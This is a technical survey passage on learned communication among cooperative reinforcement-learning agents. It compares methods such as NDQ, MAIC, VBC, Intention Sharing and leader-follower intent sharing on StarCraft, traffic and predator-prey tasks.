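Wang and colleagues ran the harder tests on six StarCraft II battles and reduced each unit's sight range from 9 to 2. Messages had three components, $\beta$ was $10^{-5}$, and training lasted 20 million steps. With no messages cut, NDQ did better than QMIX and than QMIX combined with TarMAC's attention. Its lead over QMIX was clearest in three battles that depend on hidden positions or exact timing. In one, ten exploding Banelings scattered among cliffs must find an enemy that only a flying scout, the Overseer, can see.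 In another, three Banelings must attack together, because otherwise a medical unit heals the enemy.

Wang and colleagues then cut 80% of NDQ's messages during testing, starting with those whose means were closest to zero, and found no significant loss in performance. Win rates collapsed when they cut all the messages, so the remaining 20% carried information the team needed. TarMAC's performance dropped sharply when they removed the 80% of its messages with the smallest attention weights, though TarMAC isn't trained to handle missing messages.

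Some of these battles need very few messages. In the battle with the Overseer and ten Banelings, the eleven agents form 110 sender-recipient pairs, and the minimal strategy that Wang and colleagues describe uses ten of them, or 9%. The 80% figure is therefore partly due to the battles themselves. NDQ's contribution was to use the means to identify which messages to keep.

When Yuan and colleagues repeated the cutting test on MMM2, a very hard StarCraft battle, NDQ's win rate fell from 72.5% with all its messages to 35.0% with 10% cut, 19.4% with 80% cut and 7.5% with 90% cut. Two of NDQ's creators, Jianhao Wang and Chongjie Zhang, also worked on this test, so unfamiliarity with the system is an unlikely explanation. One possible reason is that training was much shorter, at 2 million steps. The penalty may also have been too weak to move uninformative components towards zero, since with $\beta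 = 10^{-5}$ it is only 0.00008 for a component of mean 4. Replacing those components with zeros would then give recipients inputs unlike those in training. The test itself may also have contributed, because it removed messages in ascending order of value. If this meant signed values, it would have removed strongly negative components first, and under NDQ's penalty those are as informative as strongly positive ones.

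### Replacing the threshold with a gate

NDQ's threshold is set by hand after training, and the right setting varies by task (2 for the sensors and 3 in the hallway). Recipients also train without the cuts that the threshold will later make.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based on Representational Communication for Large-Scale Traffic Signal Control* (Bokade, Jin and Amato, 2023) replaces the threshold with learned gates. In its system, QRC-TSC, each traffic signal computes one message of five components and, for each neighbouring signal, five gates that determine which components that neighbour receives. During training, Gumbel-sigmoid adds random noise to each gate's score and passes the result through a smooth curve from 0 to 1. The output approximates an on-off choice but still has a slope, so the gates can be trained together with the rest of the system, without the REINFORCE method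 that IC3Net needs. Recipients also train on messages with components already missing.

| Method | Queue, 4×4 grid | Share of channel used | Queue, Pasubio | Share of channel used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX, no messages | 29.62 | 0% | 35.66 | 0% |
| QMIX with TarMAC | 23.53 | 100% | 34.29 | 100% |
| NDQ | 47.91 | 90.63% | 19.88 | 93.75% |
| QRC-TSC | 7.81 | 47.37% | 14.74 | 63.41% |

The queues are average numbers of stopped vehicles, on an artificial grid of streets and in a simulation of the Pasubio district of Bologna. NDQ's threshold removed less than a tenth of the message traffic on either network. On the grid, NDQ had longer queues than traffic signals that sent no messages, but its average waiting time was the second shortest, at 37 seconds, compared with 17 for QRC-TSC and 54 for QMIX. QRC-TSC did better on both measures in both networks. The gates may not account for the whole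 gain, because QRC-TSC also differs from NDQ in other ways, such as computing one shared message for all neighbours.

Bokade and colleagues also forced the trained signals to send every component. In Pasubio, this gave worse results than sending none, which they attribute to redundant information. However, the signals had trained with about a third of the components missing, so full messages also differed from those used in training. Even with the gates, the designer must still choose the maximum message length in advance.

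Even after the sender filters its messages, the recipient may still combine overlapping or irrelevant material. Sun, He and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Communication Efficiency in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from the Dimensional Analysis Perspective*, took a trained system that already filters messages at the sender and set randomly chosen parts of the recipient's combined message to zero. Some of these deletions improved performance in a StarCraft battle. This suggests that some harmful content gets past the sender's filter, although a few deletions will look good by chance if enough are tried.

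### Adding messages to the recipient's Q-values

*Efficient Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Variance Based Control* (Zhang, Zhang and Lin, 2019) describes Variance Based Control (VBC), in which an agent asks for messages only when its two best actions are close in value. VBC also depends on hand-set thresholds. A message contains one number for each of the recipient's possible actions, and the recipient adds these numbers to its own Q-values. Equal numbers would not change the ranking of actions, so the variance of the numbers indicates how much the message could matter. Training penalises this variance, and a teammate replies to a request only if the variance of its message exceeds a threshold. In one example, an agent's Q-values are 0.1, 2.2 and 2.3. The top two differ by 0.1, which is below the first threshold of 1.0, so the agent asks for help. One teammate's message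 is (0.04, 0.4, −0.1). Its variance of 0.044 exceeds the second threshold of 0.02, so the teammate replies. Another teammate doesn't reply, because its message has a variance of 0.007. Adding the first teammate's message changes the Q-values to 0.14, 2.6 and 2.2, so the agent switches from the third action to the second. Across six StarCraft battles, between 4% and 36% of agent pairs communicated at a given step on average, and VBC won about as often as full communication, or more often. But the thresholds came from a separate search for each battle, and the variance threshold ranged from 0.002 to 0.15.

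MAIC (Multi-Agent Incentive Communication), the system of Yuan and colleagues, also adds messages to Q-values but tailors them to each recipient. Sender $i$ first uses its own history and the identity of teammate $j$ to compute a vector $z_{ij}$, its model of that teammate. From $h_i$ and $z_{ij}$, another network computes $v_{ij}$, with one number per action. The sender also weights its teammates by importance, with weights $\alpha_{ij}$ that add up to 1, and the recipient's values become

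$$Q_j(h_j, \cdot) = Q_j^{loc}(h_j, \cdot) + \sum_{i \ne j} \alpha_{ij}\,v_{ij}.$$

The sender computes the weights using an attention-like match, whereas in TarMAC the recipient computes them. The sender can therefore skip sending a message when its weight is low.

The vector $z_{ij}$ is meant to anticipate the teammate's action. Yuan and colleagues set out to maximise the mutual information between the two, and derive a loss that compares two distributions over $z_{ij}$, one computed without knowledge of the teammate's action and one computed with it:

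$$\mathcal{L}_m = \sum_{i \ne j}\mathbb{E}\Big[D_{KL}\big(p(z_{ij} \mid h_i, j)\,\|\,q_\xi(z_{ij} \mid h_i, a_j, j)\big)\Big].$$

This loss is weaker than NDQ's. It falls to zero if $q_\xi$ equals $p$ regardless of the action, so on its own it doesn't force $z_{ij}$ to predict anything. At least part of the training pressure to make $z_{ij}$ predictive has to come from the task reward.

To make communication sparse, training also penalises the entropy of each sender's weights. For an agent with three teammates, equal weights have an entropy of 1.10, while weights of 0.94, 0.06 and 0 have an entropy of 0.23. The sender drops any link with a weight below $\delta/n$, where $n$ is the number of agents and $\delta$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. At one moment in a foraging game with four agents, the strictest setting, $\delta = 1$, would have kept four of the twelve links. Every MAIC agent sends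 at least one message at every step, even in a task like independent search, because its weights add up to 1 and at least one of them is therefore always above the threshold.

MAIC solved the three-agent hallway. Over 13 StarCraft battles, its average win rate was nearly 20% above those of the other systems, and it did best on ten of them. NDQ did worse overall than QMIX. In the cutting test on MMM2, MAIC won 96.7% of games with all messages and 96.5% with 90% of them cut. VBC's win rate also changed little, falling from 59.8% to 57.8%. When MAIC or VBC omits a message, nothing is added to the recipient's Q-values, and the inputs to the recipient's network stay the same. In NDQ, omitting a message component changes the input to the network that computes those values.

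Yuan and colleagues also tested MAIC with parts removed. A version that weighted all teammates equally still beat QMIX and was second only to full MAIC. A version without teammate models did about as well as QMIX, which they take as evidence that the models matter. But an agent without teammate models has to send everyone the same message, so the benefit could come from tailoring messages to each teammate by any method. A larger QMIX network did no better than MAIC, so the gain doesn't come only from network size.

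### A comparison from 2026

*LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested all three systems on SMACv2, a successor to SMAC that randomises the units and starting positions in every episode. The table gives percentage win rates after 3 million steps in five-against-five battles for each of StarCraft's three factions.

| Method | Terran | Protoss | Zerg |
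|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX, no messages | 61.7 | 48.4 | 34.8 |
| All observations shared | 18.4 | 16.9 | 6.8 |
| TarMAC | 29.7 | 22.6 | 15.5 |
| NDQ | 59.2 | 48.0 | 38.8 |
| MAIC | 63.8 | 51.9 | 38.6 |
| QMIX given the full state | 64.8 | 56.4 | 40.1 |
| LMAC | 67.9 | 58.0 | 42.2 |

NDQ and MAIC scored close to QMIX, which uses no messages, and most of the differences were no larger than the variation between training runs. TarMAC scored 19 to 32 points below QMIX, and agents that shared all their observations scored even lower. The theorem that full sharing is never worse assumes that agents make the best use of what they receive, but these agents had only 3 million steps to learn to use a much larger input.

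The benchmark also leaves little room for communication to help. Even when QMIX received the full game state, it gained only 3 to 8 points, so the small gains of NDQ and MAIC are weak evidence of how they would do where messages are essential. TarMAC did badly on the benchmark, winning 22.5% of games in the battle with the Overseer and ten Banelings and 12.1% in a version of the three-Baneling battle.

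Bae and colleagues' system, LMAC, won 96.2% and 75.2% of those games. Before training, a large language model reads a description of the task and writes a short program that turns observations into messages. It then revises the program twice, based on how well each agent can reconstruct the game's state. When TarMAC's messages replaced the program's and the rest of LMAC's training procedure stayed the same, the win rates fell to 25.2% and 16.6%, so most of the gap in these battles came from what the messages contained. In the Overseer battle, LMAC's messages contained observations: the enemy's position relative to the Overseer, a fixed reference point and the identities of visible teammates.

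### Where the sender's own plan comes in

NDQ's message objective includes the recipient's action $A_j$ but not the sender's own next action, and its entropy penalty discourages revealing the latter. The sender computes its message from its history alone, so the message can't contain more information about the sender's next action than about that history, and NDQ penalizes information about the history. The sender's plan is worth including only if it helps to determine what the recipient will do.

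Even then, the message need not identify it as a plan. The single number that sensor 3 sends to sensor 1 can be read as an observation (a target is present in area 2), an intent (sensor 3 is about to scan area 2) or a recommendation (sensor 1 should switch off). Under the best policy, all three are true at the same moments, so they score the same on NDQ's objective and earn the same reward. They would differ only if sensor 3 saw the target but did not scan area 2. CoDe, which sends explicit intents, is motivated by the criticism that messages of this kind leave the sender's intent unclear.

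MAIC's messages are numerical recommendations. A sender can take its own plan into account, so an agent heading for goal A could raise its teammate's value for goal B. The teammate would then go to B without being told where the sender was going. A recipient also gets only the sum of everyone's numbers, which bypasses the recurrent network that serves as its memory. The message affects later steps only through the action just taken, so the recipient cannot store a teammate's plan for several steps ahead.

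Messages can still correlate with what the sender does. Bokade and colleagues plotted the messages of one traffic signal and found that they varied with the signal's choice of green phase. They concluded that the agents conveyed their "action intentions". But a signal chooses its phase from the traffic it observes, and its messages varied with that traffic too, so the same pattern would appear if the messages described only the queues. The plot also doesn't show whether neighbouring signals used the messages to predict the next phase.

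## Intention Sharing: sending an imagined future

In Intention Sharing, the system of Kim and colleagues, each agent simulates its next few steps before sending a message, using learned models of its teammates and surroundings. It then compresses this imagined trajectory into a short vector and sends it to all the other agents. Messages are therefore designed to carry the sender's plan, whereas in NDQ and MAIC, training determines whether they contain anything about it.

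### Imagining the next steps

The simulation starts from what agent $i$ really observes and does at step $t$, the pair $(o_t^i, a_t^i)$. An action predictor $f_a$ first guesses the other agents' actions from agent $i$'s own observation:

$$\hat a_t^{-i} = f_a(o_t^i),$$

where $-i$ stands for everyone except agent $i$ and a hat marks a prediction. An observation predictor $f_o$ then estimates how the observation will change, and the agent adds this change to what it sees now:

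$$\hat o_{t+1}^i = o_t^i + f_o(o_t^i, a_t^i, \hat a_t^{-i}).$$

Finally, the agent's own current policy chooses the next action from the predicted observation and the messages $m_{t-1}$ it last received:

$$\hat a_{t+1}^i = \pi_i(\hat o_{t+1}^i, m_{t-1}).$$

The predicted observation and action become the next inputs, and the cycle repeats until the trajectory has $H$ steps,

$$\tau^i = (\tau_t, \hat\tau_{t+1}, \dots, \hat\tau_{t+H-1}),$$

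where each $\tau$ is an observation paired with an action. Only the first pair is real. The main experiments use $H = 5$, so each message covers the present and four imagined steps.

The received messages stay fixed during the rollout, so the agent imagines responding to the same messages at every step. Kim and colleagues tried predicting future messages too, but this made the bias worse. The action predictor doesn't use messages, though Kim and colleagues note that it could. A teammate's message therefore affects what agent $i$ plans to do, but not what it expects that teammate to do next.

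*Model-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhang and Zhang, 2022) discusses Intention Sharing alongside MACI, a 2020 design. In MACI, neighbours also exchange encoded rollouts, and they do so over several rounds. MACI has no separate model of the other agents' actions.

### A three-step rollout by hand

Two predators hunt in a straight corridor with prey at 0 and 8 metres. Agent 1 stands at 5 metres and its teammate at 12, and both walk one metre per step. Agent 1's policy is to head for the prey at 8 unless the teammate is closer to it, in which case agent 1 heads for the prey at 0. The action predictor correctly predicts that the teammate will walk left, but the observation predictor overestimates the teammate's speed as 1.6 metres per step. This example leaves out messages.

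| Step | Imagined positions (agent 1, teammate) | Imagined action | True positions | True action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $t$ | (5, 12), real | +1 | (5, 12) | +1 |
| $t+1$ | (6, 10.4) | +1 | (6, 11) | +1 |
| $t+2$ | (7, 8.8) | −1 | (7, 10) | +1 |
| $t+3$ | (6, 7.2) | −1 | (8, 9) | 0, at the prey |

At $t+1$ the teammate's imagined position is off by 0.6 metres, which doesn't change agent 1's imagined action. At $t+2$ it is off by 1.2 metres, so the teammate appears to be 0.8 metres from the prey while agent 1 is one metre away. Agent 1 therefore imagines turning back, when in reality it would have walked straight to the prey. One step later, its own imagined position is wrong too, by two metres.

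### From trajectory to message

The agent compresses the trajectory with attention:

$$m_t^i = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \alpha_h\, W_V\tau_{t+h-1}, \qquad \alpha_h \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{q^{\top}W_K\tau_{t+h-1}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad q = W_Q\,[m_{t-1}^1 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, m_{t-1}^N],$$

where $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are learned matrices, $d_k$ is the length of the keys and the weights $\alpha_h$ add up to 1. In TarMAC, each recipient weights the senders. Here the sender weights the steps of its own plan, and the previous round of messages forms the query, so an agent can emphasise different parts of its plan depending on what it has heard. Every teammate receives the same vector at every step, which means that Intention Sharing is neither targeted nor sparse.

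Suppose agent 1's real step has a matching score 0.69 higher than the three imagined ones, which all score the same, so the weights are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. If $W_V$ copies agent 1's position and action, the message is $(5.8, 0.2)$. With perfect predictions it would have been $(6.2, 0.8)$. The false turn therefore reaches the teammate as a weaker move to the right, and the message doesn't show when the turn is supposed to happen.

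Some of this vagueness comes from the formula, which contains no step numbers. Shuffling the steps would leave the message unchanged, so a recipient can only infer their order from the positions and actions themselves. The messages are also short, with five numbers in predator-prey and three in the other two tasks to represent a five-step plan.

### Training for accuracy and training for usefulness

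The two predictors learn from recorded experience. With $o'$ as the observation that really followed, their losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_a = \mathbb{E}\big[(f_a(o^i) - a^{-i})^2\big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_o = \mathbb{E}\big[\big((o'^i - o^i) - f_o(o^i, a^i, \hat a^{-i})\big)^2\big].$$

Both losses measure error on a single step, and no loss compares the whole imagined trajectory with what happened. Squared error also works badly when a teammate acts differently in the same situation. If the teammate goes left (−1) half the time and right (+1) the other half, the prediction with the lowest loss is 0, an action the teammate never takes.

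Everything else learns from reward through MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), a widely used method for continuous actions. Each agent has a policy $\mu_i$ and a critic $Q_i$, which, like TarMAC's critic, uses joint information $x$ and everyone's actions $\mathbf{a}$ during training. The critic minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\big(r_i + \gamma\,Q_i^{-}(x', \mathbf{a}') - Q_i(x, \mathbf{a})\big)^2\big],$$

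where $Q_i^{-}$ is a slowly updated copy of the critic, and $x'$ and $\mathbf{a}'$ belong to the next step. The policy then shifts its action in whichever direction raises $Q_i$. The gradients of all the agents' policies also flow back into the three attention matrices, much as in DIAL.

Training therefore optimizes the predictors for accuracy and the attention matrices for team reward. It doesn't require that recipients be able to recover the plan from the message. The message is an intent because of what goes into it, and recipients may be using only part of that information.

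### Predators, landmarks and junctions

Kim and colleagues tested the system on three tasks, all modified to demand more coordination. In predator-prey, two, three or four predators chase nine prey at fixed positions on a continuous plane. With two or three predators, all start at the same random position and one can make a catch alone, so the team has to spread out. With four, the predators start at separate random positions and a catch takes two of them at once, so they have to spread out in pairs. The reward for a catch starts at 1. Each time the team catches all the prey, the prey reappear and the reward rises by 1.

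In cooperative navigation, three agents must each cover a landmark of their own colour. Kim and colleagues enlarged the agents to make collisions more likely, and set the penalty for a collision at 5 and the reward for each covered landmark at 1. In the traffic junction, three or four cars follow assigned routes and choose how far to move at each step. A car gains 20 for arriving without a collision, loses 10 for a collision and receives a small penalty that grows with time on the road.

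The Intention Sharing paper rebuilt the rival systems on MADDPG with the same layer sizes and learning rate, gave all the learned messages the same length, and averaged the results over ten training runs. This is fairer than comparing published scores, though the rebuilt TarMAC is small, with messages of three to five numbers. Intention Sharing did best across the tasks. The paper reports learning curves but no table of final scores, so the margins are hard to state exactly.

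DIAL, TarMAC and ATOC beat MADDPG without messages in every setting except predator-prey with four predators, where they gained nothing. Intention Sharing did improve on MADDPG there. This is the strongest result for sending intents, and it fits the example of two agents and two goals. All four predators can see every position, but they need to know who will go where, and with whom.

However, DIAL, TarMAC and ATOC helped the smaller teams of two or three predators, which also see everything, so sharing observations can't explain the gain. Training may have pushed the senders to turn their observations into something close to their next action, in which case these systems were already sending crude intents.

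In the traffic junction, each car observes its own route and the other cars' positions, but not their routes. The baseline that sends raw observations and actions therefore gave every car the missing routes, yet it performed no better than having no communication. The one-step delay should hardly matter here, because a car's route stays the same until it arrives. If the policies failed to pick out the route from a long raw vector, some of Intention Sharing's advantage at the junction may come from learned compression rather than forecasting.

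### Keeping the forecast private

Imagining the future might help an agent even without sharing what it imagines. To test this, Kim and colleagues gave each agent its own imagined trajectory as an extra input and removed all communication. These agents did worse than agents that shared their trajectories, and Kim and colleagues conclude that sharing the trajectory matters more than having it.

The comparison is directly relevant to the argument that intents are redundant. The predators all see the same positions and receive the same messages, but each has its own network and can only approximate its teammates' policies with its action predictor. The sender uses its real policy to make a forecast, so that forecast can be better than the recipient's guess.

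However, the control was run only with two and three predators. With those team sizes, DIAL, TarMAC and ATOC also beat silent agents, so part of the benefit may come from having any trained channel at all. Agents that keep their forecasts private but exchange observation messages would have been a closer comparison. The control also leaves out the four-predator case, where the other systems' messages didn't help and the obvious alternative explanation for Intention Sharing's success is that agents benefit from forecasting even without sharing the forecast.

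A newer system, described in *Empowering Multi-Robot Cooperation via Sequential World Models* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025), partially replicates this result. Its robots plan one after another, each receiving the planned actions and predicted states of those before it. The full system did best in the ablation, so sharing forecasts helped again. Robots that planned with private forecasts came second, and robots that exchanged single-step messages without any world model came last. The robots in last place also could not plan ahead, which probably explains much of the gap between them and those in second.

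Zhao and colleagues also measured forecast accuracy in a task where two robot hands open a bottle. Models that used the other hand's predictions were about as accurate as a single model of both hands, and much more accurate than models that worked without them. Intention Sharing lacks this benefit because its predictors do not use the messages.

### Averaging the steps, and looking further ahead

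In another control, Kim and colleagues replaced the attention weights with equal ones. At the three-car junction, agents that sent this plain average learned faster and ended higher than agents without messages, but did worse than agents with attention. With four predators, they learned faster than agents without messages but ended at about the same level. For the hardest task, the sender therefore had to emphasise the right part of its imagined future as well as send it.

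Using equal weights also removes the query, through which received messages directly shape the next message. Without the query, they can shape it only through the actions in the rollout. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

Kim and colleagues also varied the horizon in the same two settings. Agents with $H = 7$ learned more slowly than those with $H = 3$ or $H = 5$, though all three versions ended above the baseline. Learning could have slowed because the added steps in a longer trajectory are less reliable, or because more steps had to fit into a message of the same length. The best horizon probably depends on the task. In *IntNet*, Parada, Yu and Angeloudis (2026) found that success in a simulated lane merge fell when agents looked more than two steps ahead.

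### What the attention weights show

Kim and colleagues averaged the attention weights over whole episodes with three predators, once in the standard task and once in a version where each predator sees only teammates within a certain range.

| | Present | +1 | +2 | +3 | +4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All teammates visible | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Only nearby teammates visible | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
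| Equal weighting | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The Intention Sharing paper concludes that agents with a full view mainly send the present and the farthest imagined step, while agents with a limited view mainly send the present and the next step. It attributes the difference to observations being more worth sharing when agents see less. The numbers support this only weakly. The present gets slightly less weight when the view is limited, although the explanation predicts more, and the farthest step's weight of 0.20 is what an even split would give it.

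In both versions, the present is the only step that gets much more than an equal share of the weight. This is odd, because the system is built to send an imagined future and raw messages with the same content as the present step brought no gain. Still, the four imagined steps together get about two thirds of the weight.

The average weights also don't show changes within an episode. In one example, two predators were approaching different prey, and each put its highest weight on the step at which it expected to arrive, which was the second step of one predator's trajectory and the fourth of the other's. Such shifts could explain why attention beats equal weighting even though the average weights are nearly equal. This is a guess, because the weights come from teams of three and the predator-prey ablation from a team of four. Weights are also an imperfect measure of influence, because neighbouring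 steps resemble each other and $W_V$ may discard much of what they contain.

### How errors grow over the rollout

Each prediction in a rollout starts from the previous one and inherits its error. If the model adds an error of at most $\epsilon$ per step, and one step of the dynamics stretches any existing error by at most a factor $L$, then the error after $k$ predictions is at most

$$\epsilon\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{k-1}) = \epsilon\,\frac{L^k - 1}{L - 1} \qquad (L \ne 1).$$

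*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a rough version of this bound. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $L = 1.5$, the bound is 0.81 after four predictions ($H = 5$) and 2.08 after six ($H = 7$). With $L = 0.5$, it stays below 0.2 however long the rollout. Lambert, Pister and Calandra observed this difference in experiments (*Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, 2022). The error soon levelled off in stable simulated systems but grew quickly in systems close to instability.

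Positions on a plane lie between these cases. Nothing corrects a misplaced predator's position, so in the corridor example the teammate's error grew by 0.6 at every step. The policy made this error worse. When an agent switches abruptly between goals, a tiny error near the switching point can reverse its next action, and no fixed $L$ accounts for that.

Lambert and colleagues also gave their models the true sequence of actions, whereas an Intention Sharing agent must guess its teammates' actions at each step. A recent experiment with language models suggests how much this guessing can reduce prediction accuracy. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, trained models to predict the next board in Diplomacy, a game in which seven players write their orders in secret. The scores below, out of 100, measure how many units a model placed correctly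 at the fifth step of a rollout.

| Fine-tuned Qwen3-8B | Starting from the true board at each step | Starting from its own last prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Knows all players' orders | 97.9 | 94.1 |
| Knows one player's orders | 86.5 | 55.4 |

Without the other players' orders, the model did 11 points worse when it started from the true board and 39 points worse when it had to build on its own predictions. A trained teammate should be easier to predict than a rival Diplomacy player, but the result shows why a teammate's intent could be valuable inside the rollout, where Intention Sharing doesn't use it.

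The forecasts are worst at the start of an episode, when no messages have arrived and the policy receives zeros in their place. Kim and colleagues expected the mismatch between imagined and real trajectories to shrink as the agents exchanged messages. They illustrate this with one episode in which predators 1 and 3 both planned to go left at the first step. After the first messages arrived, predator 3 planned to go to the prey near the centre instead, while predator 1 kept its plan. The exchange prevented a clash, even though predator 3 dropped the plan it had sent. Kim and colleagues did not measure how quickly the mismatch shrinks in general.

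### Larger teams and limited sight

The original experiments involved at most four agents, which could see nearly everything that mattered except the hidden routes at the junction. Kim and colleagues published attention weights, but no scores, for predators with limited sight. They also didn't compare their system with NDQ.

Liu, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Intention Sharing via Leader-Follower Forest*, tested Intention Sharing, NDQ and TarMAC on a harder task. Eight predators hunted eight prey on a 10×10 grid, and each saw only the 5×5 area around it. Two adjacent predators had to attempt a catch at the same moment to earn 10 points, and the team received a penalty if a predator tried alone. Intention Sharing failed to solve the task. NDQ learned it, although its results varied widely between runs when the penalty reached 2. TarMAC became unstable or failed as the penalty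 grew.

Liu and colleagues blame agents that revise their plans after hearing each other, which makes the announced intents false. Poor forecasts could also make intents false. A predator that sees a quarter of the grid can't predict the moves of teammates outside its view, and Wang, Zhang and Zhang list modelling other agents under partial observability as an open problem. The test also shortened the horizon from 5 to 3, used discrete actions, and replaced MADDPG with a method that adds up the agents' Q-values, all at the same time. Liu and colleagues were also testing a rival system of their own. Even so, a lone attempt at a catch is a mistake that a reliable intent should prevent, and NDQ's messages, which contain no explicit plan, worked better here.

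## When agents change their plans after announcing them

Liu and colleagues use the term "message deceiving" for a mismatch between an agent's announced intent and its final action, though no agent is trying to deceive another. The mismatch can happen even when every agent announces its real plan.

### Two cars at a crossroads

In their example, two cars arrive at a crossroads and both announce "wait". Each car hears that the other will give way, so both move and collide. Suppose the team gets these rewards:

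| | Car 2 waits | Car 2 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1 waits | 0 | 1 |
| Car 1 moves | 1 | −10 |

Car $i$ first picks an intent from its own observation, $\tilde u_i = \pi(o_i)$. After receiving the other car's intent, it picks a final action, $u_i = \pi(o_i, \tilde u_j)$. Message deceiving occurs if $\tilde u_i \ne u_i$ for either car, and it hurts the team if $Q(u_1, u_2) < Q(\tilde u_1, \tilde u_2)$. Here the team's value falls from 0 to −10, even though each car's change was the best reply to the intent it received and would have earned 1 if the other car had followed its announced intent.

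A second exchange doesn't help. If the cars announce their new plans before acting, each hears "move" and switches back to waiting, so the team gets 0. After a third exchange, both move again and crash. If each car always chooses its best response to the other's latest announcement, they crash after an odd number of revisions and both wait after an even number.

The cars keep making the same choice because both follow the same rule on mirror-image information, like the identical agents that had to choose between two goals. Randomising their actions helps little. If each car moves with probability $p$, the expected reward is $2p(1-p) - 10p^2$, which is at most $1/12$. Randomising their announcements works much better. Each car tosses a coin to announce "move" or "wait". If the announcements differ, both cars keep to them, and otherwise they toss again. After $k$ rounds the cars have compatible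 plans with probability $1 - 2^{-k}$, which is 0.5 after one round and 0.94 after four. If the announcements still match after the last round, both cars wait. The scheme needs both the coin tosses and a rule that the cars stop revising once their plans fit.

### One-way and two-way announcements

Joseph Farrell analysed nearly the same scheme in 1987, as Crawford (1998) explains in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*. "Cheap talk" means messages that are free to send and bind nobody. In Farrell's model, two players simultaneously announce their intended actions, for one or more rounds, before playing the game Battle of the Sexes. They take the first compatible pair of announcements literally and ignore the others.

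In Ellingsen and Östling's version of the game, from *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, the players earn nothing if they choose the same action. Otherwise, the one who plays H gets 3 and the one who plays L gets 1. Without messages, each player can expect 0.75 in the symmetric equilibrium. Under Farrell's rule, one round of announcements raises this to 0.975, but no number of rounds raises it above 1, even though players who coordinate average 2 each. Ellingsen and Östling attribute the shortfall to conflicting interests, since each player would rather be the one who plays H. The two cars share a reward, so they don't have this conflict, and with enough rounds they can get as close to certain coordination as they like.

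Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989), in *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game*, tested the game on people. Players coordinated best when only one of them made announcements. They had more conflict when both did, though three rounds of announcements worked better than one. Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues (2025), in *Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information*, also gave each player private information and again found higher payoffs with one-way communication.

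Two-way talk is sometimes a better choice than one-way talk. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, in *Communication in Coordination Games*, also studied games in which both players do best by taking the same action, but another action is safer. Only two-way announcements always led people to the best outcome. This is plausibly because a player who announces the risky action and hears nothing back still doesn't know whether the other player will take it too.

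### Letting leaders decide first

Liu and colleagues address this problem with one-way announcements. The leader picks an action, announces it and sticks to it, and the follower picks its own after learning the leader's. At the crossroads, this earns a reward of 1 every time.

In one-step games for two agents, they compared this one-sided sharing with no sharing and with full sharing, in which both agents announce an action and both may revise it. Only agents with one-sided sharing solved the games reliably. But the agents acted entirely at random during this training, which probably favoured one-sided sharing. A recipient learns almost nothing from an announced action that the sender may replace with a random one, whereas a leader always takes the action it announces.

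One-sided sharing also avoids QMIX's limit on what the agents' values can represent. That limit applies here too because the system adds up individual Q-values. Suppose the two cars learn from random play without messages. Waiting earns 0.5 on average and moving earns −4.5, so both cars learn to wait. If the follower's Q-value also takes the leader's action as an input, it can represent the whole reward table, and the follower learns to move exactly when the leader waits.

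A larger team needs to work out who should lead whom. The system, IS-LFF (intention sharing via leader-follower forest), does this afresh at every step. Each agent turns its observation and its first intent into a query and a key, and attention gives the weight $w_{ij}$ with which agent $i$ depends on agent $j$. For example, four cars at two separate crossroads might have these weights:

| | on car 1 | on car 2 | on car 3 | on car 4 |
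|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1 depends | – | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Car 2 depends | 0.90 | – | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Car 3 depends | 0.10 | 0.10 | – | 0.80 |
| Car 4 depends | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | – |

Each car's score is the sum of its column minus the sum of its row, so a car scores high when others depend on it. The scores are 0.1, 0, 0 and −0.1, so car 1 leads the first tree. The algorithm then finds the strongest link from a car outside the tree to a car inside it, which is car 2's link to car 1, with a weight of 0.90. This is also car 2's strongest link to any car, so car 2 follows car 1. The next strongest link into the tree has a weight of only 0.10, and cars 3 and 4 both depend far more on each other. The algorithm therefore starts a second tree led by car 3, which scores higher than car 4, and car 4 follows it. In the resulting forest of two trees, neither pair waits for the other.

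In a deeper tree, an agent receives the settled actions of its leader, its leader's leader and so on up to the root. The forest restricts only who receives these intents, and every agent still receives observation messages from the whole team.

Training treats the table of weights as an action. The reward for that action depends partly on the team's estimated value and partly on how much messages widen the gap between each agent's two highest Q-values. The gap measures confidence, and a confident agent can still be wrong, but the gap term counts only a tenth as much as the team's value.

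### How well the order works

In the predator-prey task where Intention Sharing failed, IS-LFF learned quickly and reliably at every penalty. A follower attempts a catch only if its leader has announced one. IS-LFF also did better than CommNet, TarMAC, NDQ and Intention Sharing in four SMAC battles, two rated hard and two super hard.

The more informative comparison is between the learned forest and other ways of passing intents. In one version, all agents exchanged intents through attention and revised them over three rounds, much like the cars that keep making their best replies. This version did poorly in StarCraft and failed in predator-prey at a penalty of 2.25. Liu and colleagues conclude that message deceiving is widespread, but they infer this from the results and did not count how often agents changed an announced action.

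Agents that decided one after another in a fixed line did much better. In predator-prey, they learned faster at first than agents using the learned forest, though the forest agents scored higher by the end. Results with a random forest fluctuated considerably. A good part of the benefit therefore comes from having any stable order, and learning the order adds to it.

Communicating in order makes agents wait. In a line of eight predators, the last must wait for seven messages, one after another, whereas a forest with three levels needs only two. IS-LFF can limit the depth by detaching agents that are too deep and attaching them to new leaders higher up. Lower limits reduced waiting time considerably, but if the limit is too low, agents send hardly any intents and coordinate less well.

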